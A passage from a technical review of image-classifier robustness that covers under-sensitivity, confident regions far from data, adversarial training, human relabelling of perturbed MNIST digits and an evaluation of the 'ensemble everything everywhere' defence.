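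A flawless classifier would have such directions too, and the number of pixels and the architecture don't determine where the boundaries lie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was as close as possible. They found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which can itself create under-sensitivity.

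### Too sensitive one way, not enough the other

Balasubramanian and colleagues also analyse a linear map that turns d numbers into d others without losing any information. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is called the condition number. Take a map from two pixel values to two outputs:

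y₁ = 0.505x₁ + 0.495x₂
y₂ = 0.495x₁ + 0.505x₂

Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.1. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by 0.1 changes each output by only 0.001. The singular values are 1 and 0.01, so the condition number is 100. Multiplying the map by 100 would correct the second response to 0.1, but it would also raise the first to 10. A map with a large condition number must therefore be over-sensitive in some directions or under-sensitive in others.

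The proof assumes a large condition number and doesn't show that training produces one. A rotation, for example, has a condition number of 1 and involves no compromise. Balasubramanian and colleagues also present the argument for tasks such as regression, where the whole output matters, and not for classification. A classifier that turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 scores must be insensitive, to first order, in at least 149,528 directions at every image. This insensitivity does harm only if the classifier ignores things that matter to people, which depends on what it has learned.

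### Features that the loss lets a network ignore

Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low whenever the network is confident of the right labels. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that any feature that predicts the labels well enough will make the loss low, so nothing pushes the network to use the other features as well.

One example from Jacobsen and colleagues is a classifier that decides which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. With radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, and a threshold halfway between, it would misclassify fewer than one outer point in 10²⁵. Yet changing only the last coordinate can move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network on these spheres. It classified every test point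 correctly, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

Most networks discard information on the way to their scores, which makes it hard to study what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, which turns the d numbers of an image into d other numbers through steps that can all run backwards. A typical step keeps half of the numbers, a, unchanged and adds some function g(a) to the other half, so subtracting g(a) undoes it. A fixed set of the outputs serves as the raw class scores (logits), and the rest play no part in the classification. On ImageNet, the network's error rate was 29.5 per cent, about the same as that of VGG-19, an older standard network. They used it to swap the content of images:

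1. Run picture A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep all the other outputs.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards to get a new picture.

The new picture looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the same confidences as A for all 1,000 classes, so it is a metamer of A for the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues also got approximately matching scores from an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting pictures with 3,000 steps of gradient descent.

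A faint change to B might be enough to give it A's scores, so these pictures alone don't show that the network ignores anything important. Jacobsen and colleagues got stronger evidence from handwritten digits by training a second classifier on only the outputs that the first one didn't use. Its error rate was 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.39 per cent for the class scores. The unused outputs evidently contained all the information needed to identify the digit.

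Their explanation uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let y be the label, z_s the class scores and z_n the unused outputs. Because the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training increases the first term on the right. Once the scores determine the label on the training images, the second term is 0, however much information about the label z_n contains on its own. Moving that information into the scores then can't lower the loss any further.

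Jacobsen and colleagues propose a loss that does penalise this. A second classifier trains to read the label from z_n, while the network trains to keep the label from being readable there. They prove that this works under three assumptions: z_n ends up with no information about the label, it gains none when someone alters the images, and knowing it doesn't make z_s more informative. The class scores then keep all the label information that is still in the altered images. (The theorem as written refers to the information in the original images, but the proof supports only this weaker version.)

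To test the loss, they planted an extra clue in the training digits and took it away at test time. One clue was a single pixel whose position gave the digit. The other was a background texture, which they later paired with digits at random. All the networks had training errors below 0.6 per cent, but their test errors were very high:

| Planted clue | ResNet, ordinary loss | Invertible network, ordinary loss | Invertible network, new loss |
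|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

Guessing would give an error of 90 per cent. The results are direct evidence that a network will largely ignore the digit if something easier predicts the label, and that changing the loss reduces the problem. In the examples that Jacobsen and colleagues show, swapping the unused outputs after the loss was changed no longer altered the digit, only the style of the handwriting.

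The new loss still leaves much of the information about the digit in the unused outputs, though. After training with this loss, a classifier given only those outputs could still identify the digit with an error rate of just 27.7 per cent. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the outputs must have held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit. The theorem's first assumption therefore didn't hold even on digits, and Jacobsen and colleagues didn't try the loss on photographs.

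Any loss that depends only on the training images would leave the classifier's outputs on other images just as unconstrained, so blaming cross-entropy in particular is probably too narrow. The huge regions that Salvatore and colleagues found in CLIP are evidence against another possible cause, training on a fixed list of labels. They don't rule out cross-entropy, because CLIP's training loss is itself a cross-entropy over which caption belongs to which image.

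### Patterns that no training image contains

Training does not change a network's weights in some directions of image space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains why. Each training step adds a weighted sum of training images to the weights of a first-layer unit. If all those images lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps the random values it had before training. The network therefore remains sensitive to patterns that no training image contains, and it responds to them essentially at random.

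Suppose that ℓ of the d directions are perpendicular to the data and that k of the m hidden units are active for an image. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the score's gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. If the data had no component in the other 2,856 and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48. The bound hardly depends on what the network has learned, and it is largest when the data occupy few dimensions.

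Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single small pattern can flip the network's answer on many images. But the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for the CIFAR-10 figures allows only about eight hidden units. Both proofs assume a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, with no penalty on large weights, and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, which photographs do only roughly. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove that a gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input makes two-layer ReLU networks easier to attack, although it doesn't affect their accuracy on new samples of the same data. If the same happens in deep networks, it could explain why LST needs to add only a faint pattern to the terrier.

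Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large ones, made the networks of Melamed and colleagues less sensitive to these patterns. Removing that sensitivity entirely, though, leads to the opposite fault. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes ReLU networks with zero training loss whose first layer responds only to the part of an image that lies in the span of the training images. Such a network would ignore any pattern outside that span, however strong, and its confident regions would extend without limit in those directions. The training images don't determine whether a network is too sensitive to such patterns or ignores them.

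Experiments on real networks support the idea that the number of pixels matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that, across many architectures, adversarial examples became easier to construct as images got larger. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

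### Confidence far from the data

The lack of a "none of these" answer doesn't by itself explain high confidence, because a network could divide its confidence evenly among the classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks do the opposite if one goes far enough. Their theorem covers networks made of linear layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. On each linear piece the raw scores are Vx + a, and the condition is that no piece has a matrix V with two identical rows. Then for almost every image x, the confidence in some class approaches 1 as one multiplies x by an ever larger number α. The proof is short:

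1. The network has finitely many linear pieces, and all of them are convex, so the ray αx eventually enters one piece and never leaves it.
2. On that piece, every raw score rises or falls in a straight line as α grows.
3. The class whose score has the highest slope pulls away from all the others, and softmax turns its growing lead into a confidence near 1.

For example, if the logit of one of two classes exceeds the other's by 0.1 for each unit of α, that class's confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 (a lead of 1) and 0.993 at α = 50 (a lead of 5).

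*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares two-class models and reports results consistent with the theorem. All the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities for data unlike their training data, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed near 0.5. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored training examples, also avoid high confidence far from those examples, where their confidence evens out across the classes.

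The theorem does little to explain the dog-like goose, however. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They also multiplied random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent, which took a median factor of 8.1 on CIFAR-10. After they cut the values back to the allowed range, 99.9 per cent of the images still had a confidence above 95 per cent. But at that factor about 88 per cent of the values are at their maximum, so the images are nearly white, whereas LST moves between two photographs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that people often overstate the theorem's scope, which is limited to ReLU. LST works nearly as well on DeiT-S, which uses a different, smooth unit.

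There is also evidence that confidence usually falls as images become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the average of the training labels, which is the best guess without seeing the image. Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activations, so the network's built-in constants dominate its output.

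The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues make the input larger and larger, while most of the shifts Kang and colleagues use don't. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to their pattern, including adversarial inputs. A search such as LST looks for such exceptions, so a network's typical behaviour on strange images is a poor guide to what the search will find. A digit network tested by Hein and colleagues had an average top confidence of 0.46 on noise images, which rose to 1.00 when they searched the neighbourhood of each image.

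### Training on the missing images

If the regions exist because training never covers them, adding images from outside the classes should shrink them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to breed unrecognisable images that networks classified with high confidence. They then gave the network an extra class for such images, retrained it, bred new ones and repeated the process. This did not work on handwritten digits. They could still breed images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set.

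On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 images in the extra class lowered the network's median confidence on newly bred images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But people had also bred 70 images to be recognisable, and the retrained network put 45 of them in the extra class. It had apparently learned the image generator's style, which would help little against images made in another way. So the lack of a "none of these" answer can't be the whole problem.

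Kang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming one without looking earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better than guessing. As the images got noisier, the predicted reward for each class drifted towards this average and the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. This drift doesn't happen for adversarial inputs, so the method probably wouldn't stop LST.

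Hein and colleagues made the most direct test, by training networks to spread their confidence evenly on noise images. In one version they used the noise as it was. In the other they first changed each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel value, to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average top confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
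|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarially altered test photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The test error was 8.87 per cent with ordinary training and 8.44 per cent with training that used worst-case noise. The network could therefore classify photographs well without its confident regions near noise, and these regions largely disappeared once training penalised them. This is good evidence that they existed because ordinary training didn't penalise them. However, the benefit was mostly limited to images near noise, since confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, hardly changed.

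Balasubramanian and colleagues expect the regions around photographs to be hard to remove for a similar reason. The goose region appears to extend towards every image of every other class, and they suggest there may be too many combinations to train against. If it extended towards only one other class, they think extra training on the contrast between those two classes might be enough. They didn't test this hypothesis.

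## Does training against small perturbations shrink these regions?

Adversarial training moves a network's confident regions away from static, but it doesn't clearly shrink them among photographs, and it seems to have widened them there in one network. For each training image, the method searches for the perturbation within a fixed size limit that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the perturbed image with the original label. This trains the network to keep the same label under small changes, including some that matter to people.

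### Why no budget suits every image

Suppose people give the image x the label y. Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that would lead people to see another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give x + Δ a class other than y }

Let x₂ be the image at that distance. No practical distance matches human judgement perfectly, so for some x there is also an image x₁ that is further from x than x₂ is but still shows y. Suppose we train a network to give the same answer everywhere within a distance ε of x.

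- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the network must label x₂ as y, which is wrong.
- If ε is smaller, the training doesn't cover x₁, and the network may misclassify it although people see no relevant change.

The first half of the argument is a matter of logic. A network that gives one answer throughout a ball can't be right about two images in it with different labels, so a budget that is too large forces errors. The second half is weaker. A small budget gives no protection outside the ball, but the network might still be right there for other reasons. The argument therefore doesn't prove that every network must reduce one fault by making the other worse.

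The right perturbation budget also differs from image to image. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, suggest that contrast matters. In their examples, perturbations with the same budget changed what low-contrast pictures seemed to show but left high-contrast pictures recognisable.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that one flaw can make a classifier both miss changes of class and react to changes that leave the class the same. They returned to the classifier that tells two concentric spheres apart but ignores some coordinates. Changing the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer. The same flaw makes the classifier too sensitive on the outer sphere, where shrinking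 the coordinates it uses and enlarging the ignored ones to compensate changes the answer although the point stays on the sphere. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a robustness test that checks only for changed answers would find no fault on the inner sphere.

### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations at the time. Their automated attack doesn't use the network at all:

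1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of other digits by small amounts that leave their labels intact.
3. Pick the altered training image closest to the test digit.
4. Change the test digit towards it, as far as the budget allows.

One version of the attack limits how much each pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another keeps the number of changed pixels small, and its successful images differed from the originals in 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a label other than the original.

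| Attack | Largest change per pixel value | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, few pixels | no limit | 55% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

One certified network comes with a mathematical proof that, for 87 per cent of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel value can make it give a label other than the original digit's. On the automated images with that budget, the network agreed with people only 60 per cent of the time (63 per cent in the detailed results), and on the hand-made images it agreed 12 per cent of the time. A network that never changed its answer would have scored about the same, because people relabelled 37 per cent of the automated images and 88 per cent of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change makes people see a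 different digit.

A change of 0.4 is large, since people easily see a stroke of that brightness on a black background. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so perturbations well below 0.5 rarely change the rounded picture, and the classifier is very robust to them. But if someone adds strokes with a brightness just under 0.5 to a 1 so that people see a 4, the rounding erases the strokes and leaves the same 1.

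### Are robust networks worse than ordinary ones?

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. The table gives the share of these images on which each network agreed with the new label, along with the network's ordinary robust accuracy.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Few pixels (55 images) | Budget 0.3 (21 images) | Budget 0.4 (37 images) |
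|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary network did best on all three sets. But the samples are small (33 per cent of 21 images is only seven), and the result depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54 per cent of the few-pixel images and none of those with a budget of 0.3, which was no better than some of the robust networks.

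A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than one without adversarial training. The training also reduced agreement on changes too large for it to give much protection. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6 per cent at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less than the network without adversarial training on images altered by 0.3 or more.

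It may seem odd that such networks still classify ordinary digits well. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that are too robust, and prove that the explanation works in a small model. Let z be 1 or −1, and give each input two main features:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign determines the label that people give;
- x₂ = z in about 99 per cent of the dataset, and −z in the rest.

Outside the dataset, x₂ has almost nothing to do with the label, but the dataset leaves out the unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is therefore right about 99 per cent of the time on this dataset. No perturbation below 1 can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also about 99 per cent. But a perturbation slightly above 0.5 reverses x₁ and therefore the true label, so an attacker who chooses such perturbations can make the classifier disagree with people every time. In MNIST, the number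 of bright pixels is similar to x₂. People don't define an 8 by it, but it helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

### Level Set Traversal on robust networks

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran LST on five adversarially trained networks, two for ImageNet and three for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the TRADES, HAT and AWP methods. The first three numeric columns give the average confidence in the source class, and the last two compare the final images with their targets.

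| Network | Source photograph | Lines to final images | Triangles | RMSE from target | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
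| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10, HAT | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.127 | 0.090 |

The robust ResNet-50 is less confident than the ordinary one on the source photographs but much more confident across the triangles (0.83 against 0.56). Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens under-sensitivity to changes far larger than the four grey levels allowed in training. A typical source and target differ by about 98 grey levels.

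The comparison isn't quite fair, because LST stopped further from the targets on the robust network, and triangles score higher when their corners stop short. In the ablations on the ordinary ResNet-50, triangles averaged 0.70 when the runs stopped at an RMSE of 0.052 from the target, and 0.61 when they stopped at 0.019. The robust network's runs stopped at 0.029, so a fair figure for the ordinary network is around 0.65. Leaving out the two sides that meet at the source widens the difference again, to 0.78 for the robust network against something between 0.44 and 0.56 for the ordinary one. After these adjustments, the effect still looks real for this pair of networks.

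The claim that adversarial training widens the regions between photographs rests on one ResNet-50 and its ordinary counterpart, which came from a different collection and may differ in other ways. The other networks don't confirm the claim. The robust DeiT-S had a lower average score than the ordinary one, although its runs also stopped further away, which should have raised its score. On CIFAR-10, the runs on robust networks ended with over a quarter of the original gap remaining. Some of their averages are above the ordinary network's 0.86 and others are below it, and there are no shorter runs on the ordinary network to compare them with.

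Adversarial training does make it harder for LST to reach the target image. The final images for the robust DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source, and their average LPIPS of 0.219 is high, though stopping LST on the ordinary ResNet-50 after 100 steps, with 37 per cent of the gap remaining, gave 0.288. Balasubramanian and colleagues still judge the DeiT-S images to be clearly closer to the target class than to the source. They also note that robust networks need more steps than ordinary ones, so longer runs might bring the images closer to the target.

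The traces probably come from the projection, which keeps the part of the source that lies along the gradient. LST's pushes are too small to explain them. A push changes a pixel value by at most 0.002, and every later step removes one per cent of that change, so pushes can hold a value at most 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 away from the target. Yet the largest difference from the target averaged 0.746 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.821 for the robust DeiT-S. Evidently the projection matters much more for these robust networks than for ordinary ones.

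These large differences must be limited to few pixels, since the overall RMSE is small. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares gradients scaled to the same length and finds far more values close to zero in robust networks, which suggests that many pixels have little effect on these networks' outputs. The pixels that still matter often belong to recognisable parts of the object. LST therefore has to leave some of the goose visible to keep a robust network's confidence in "goose" high, which is an improvement.

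### Lower dimension, fuller triangles

Salvatore and colleagues found that the effective dimension of the confident region falls as robust accuracy rises, which seems to conflict with the result for the robust ResNet-50. Both studies include networks trained with TRADES, HAT and AWP, so the apparent conflict doesn't come simply from testing different kinds of network. But the studies differ in the confidence they require, where they look and what they measure.

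Salvatore and colleagues require a confidence of at least 0.9 on CIFAR-10. They note that robust networks typically give only 0.6 to 0.7 to test photographs that they classify correctly, so the regions they measure leave out most ordinary photographs of the class. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead count images whose confidence is close to that of the source photograph. For the TRADES network, more than 99 per cent of points in the triangles are within 0.1 of the source's confidence, which for an average source sets a threshold of only about 0.65. The images above 0.9 are a subset of those above 0.65, so a low dimension for the smaller set does not limit the dimension of the larger one.

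A fixed confidence threshold also mixes up robustness with low confidence in general. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network assigns a photograph to one class with a confidence of 0.65 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Multiplying all its raw scores by about 1.6 would raise that confidence to 0.9 without changing the label of any image. The network would be just as robust, but its region above 0.9 would be larger. Some of the fall in dimension across the 18 networks could therefore reflect lower confidence in general. Lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, since samples from the most robust networks also look different, and a few show recognisable animals.

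The threshold probably doesn't remove the conflict entirely either. The TRADES triangles have an average confidence of 0.89, so a good part of their area is likely above 0.9.

LST moves between photographs, while the dimension estimates use samples that start from static. Because photographs vary in few directions, a region could come close to all of them and still have a low dimension, as long as it stayed away from static. So a low dimension doesn't rule out the blindspot images that LST finds.

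The distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured from photographs are only upper bounds and may be far too high, so they don't settle the question. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the search from static ended at a squared distance of about 600. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is only about 450 from static by the same measure, so if a network gives one ordinary photograph of the class a confidence of 0.9, the region comes closer than the search found. LST on the three robust CIFAR-10 networks ended at squared distances of roughly 37 to 50 from the target photographs, though at lower confidence.

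A set can fill the triangles between its points and still have a low dimension. A solid ball that extends in ten of the 3,072 dimensions has a participation ratio of 10, yet it contains every triangle whose corners lie in it. The 3,072 crossed sticks of the earlier example have the highest possible ratio, but the triangles between their points are almost empty. If adversarial training makes regions more compact and less spiky, their triangles should become fuller and their participation ratio should fall.

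Tramèr and colleagues mention a related finding by Logan Engstrom and others. In robust networks, it is hard to find two images that people label differently but that have nearly the same raw scores for every class. LST's task is easier because it only has to keep one class's confidence high, while the other scores can change freely.

All three differences could contribute, and the second and third would be enough to reconcile the findings. But neither study made the other's measurement. One could run LST on robust networks with a fixed threshold of 0.9, or estimate the dimension from samples that start at photographs, with a threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence. Until someone does, the safest reading is that adversarial training moves the regions away from static, while its effect on the regions between photographs varies by network.

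### Training on the images that LST finds

The obvious remedy is to add blindspot images to the training set with the labels that people would give them, but finding these images takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training usually takes about ten gradient steps per image, while LST needs 200 to 400. At the measured speed of about one second per image, one graphics card would take nearly twelve days to find one blindspot image for each of a million photographs, and training would require new ones as the network changed. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore consider such an experiment difficult to design.

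Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each MNIST digit slightly before perturbing it during training. This brings digits of different classes closer together, so a network can no longer fit the training data if its output stays the same under large changes. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often on the relabelled digits, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

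### Letting the label change

Addepalli and colleagues changed the training target instead. With a perturbation limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a perturbed frog can look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still uses "frog" as the target. In their comparison, raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1 to 64.9 per cent.

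Their method trains in the usual way up to a perturbation of 12/255. Beyond that it alternates between two kinds of image:

- Some perturbations are likely to change what people see. Here the target is a mixture of the network's prediction for the original and its prediction for a version with an even larger perturbation, so the network may move part of the way from "frog" to "deer".
- Others have to fool the network while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. These should look the same to people, and the network learns to keep its answer.

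Asking people about every training image would be far too slow, so training uses the network's own prediction instead of their judgment. This is somewhat circular, although perturbations computed from a robust network tend to resemble the target class.

| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
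| Robust accuracy at 16/255, attacks that rarely change what people see | 30.9% | 35.3% |

On a smaller network, dropping both changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2 to 77.2 per cent. Addepalli and colleagues didn't measure whether the network changes its answer when people would. They list this as an ideal goal but set it aside because human labels are hard to obtain. The nearest thing to evidence is that the gains over AWP were larger on high-contrast images, where perturbations seldom alter what people see. The results show less over-sensitivity without a loss of accuracy, but they don't show whether under-sensitivity also fell.

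In the same experiments, LPIPS with its usual features, from an ordinary AlexNet, failed to separate perturbations that changed what people saw from those that didn't. It worked with features from an adversarially trained network, so Addepalli and colleagues used a running average of the network they were training. Replacing pixel distance with a perceptual one therefore requires a network whose features already match human perception to some extent, as one would expect from the proof that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

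### Many resolutions at once

Stanislav Fort, who also worked on the dimension study, proposed with Balaji Lakshminarayanan a defence without adversarial training, called "ensemble everything everywhere". It combines three ideas:

1. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise.
2. Separate classifiers read their answers from several layers of the network.
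3. A rule called CrossMax combines the answers. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores across the layers in the same way, and finally takes the third-highest score for each class. This makes it harder for one fooled layer to decide the outcome.

The defence seemed to produce regions with the right content. When a search started from a blank image and raised the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that randomness and CrossMax were hiding weaknesses by making the gradients useless to an attacker. They worked around this in stages, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 test images from each dataset:

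| Attack (each step from the fourth row on adds to the one before) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Compute the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

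Combining this attack with a second team's lowered the figures slightly, to 10.9 and 13.6 per cent. These results replace an earlier version in which a bug, found by Fort, had allowed perturbations ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the variant that adds adversarial training, because its code and networks weren't public.

A network can therefore turn a blank image into something cat-like and still be easy to fool with small changes to real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues generated recognisable dogs and deer from the most robust networks, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about what else those networks classify as dogs and deer.

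## What do these regions imply about accuracy on new images?

A classifier can have very large confident regions and still be accurate on new photographs, because most of the strange images in those regions appear only when someone searches for them. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 76.5 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly, even though its robust accuracy is 0 per cent and its confident regions have an effective dimension of over 130,000.

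### An average and a worst case

Accuracy depends on how the classifier labels each photograph itself. Robust accuracy depends on every image in the box that the perturbation budget allows around the photograph, so a single misclassified image makes the photograph count as a failure, however small the misclassified part of the box is.

Suppose one in a million of the photographs people take lay in the goose region but looked like something else. A test set of 50,000 photographs would contain 0.05 of them on average, so most test sets would contain none, and the accuracy measured on them would be the same as if such photographs didn't exist.

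Camera noise has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of moving the terrier photograph into the goose region, where the dog-like goose lies. Getting there takes a pattern of about one grey level per pixel value, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. Camera noise can be that large, but its direction is random. If the edge of the region is roughly flat there, only movement straight towards the edge counts, and noise of that size typically moves the picture 1.6/388, or 0.004, in that direction. The noise would have to move the picture 388 times further than usual, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³²⁷⁰⁰ if the noise is normally distributed. Other patterns would work too, so the true chance is higher, but the calculation shows why a search can easily find images that noise practically never produces.

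Test accuracy also doesn't show whether a network resists such searches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 validation images. One of these, the large transformer XCiT-L12, labels 75.8 per cent correctly, almost the same share as the ordinary ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, it still labels 49.6 per cent correctly.

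### Similar, shifted and searched-for images

"New images" can mean photographs much like the training data, photographs taken or altered in unfamiliar ways, or images that someone has built to cause an error. A network can do well on one kind and badly on another. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 networks on ten datasets, including these:

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
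|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, a later set of similar photographs | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| ObjectNet, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-R, with renditions such as paintings | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-C, with noise, blur and other corruptions (a normalised score; higher is better) | 23.3 | 15.3 |

The ordinary network loses over 12 points of accuracy on photographs that are meant to be similar, and 58 on ObjectNet. Nobody searched pixel by pixel for these failures. Adversarial training made the network less accurate on ObjectNet and corrupted images but somewhat more accurate on renditions.

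Accuracy on corrupted images can also vary while test accuracy barely changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1 per cent on ImageNet and averages 41.6 per cent on corrupted images. Another ResNet-50, trained with two methods of varying the training images, has 75.8 per cent on ImageNet and averages 58.3 per cent on corrupted images.

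Even accuracy on similar images is approximate, because it measures agreement with the test set's labels, which can be wrong. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), about 12 per cent of the original ImageNet validation labels are wrong, and 3.8 per cent of the images show nothing from any of the classes.

### Measuring a region with random cuts

If the size of a region doesn't show up in test accuracy directly, it might still go along with it. Fort and colleagues looked for such a connection by cutting through image space at random. For a target class such as "cat":

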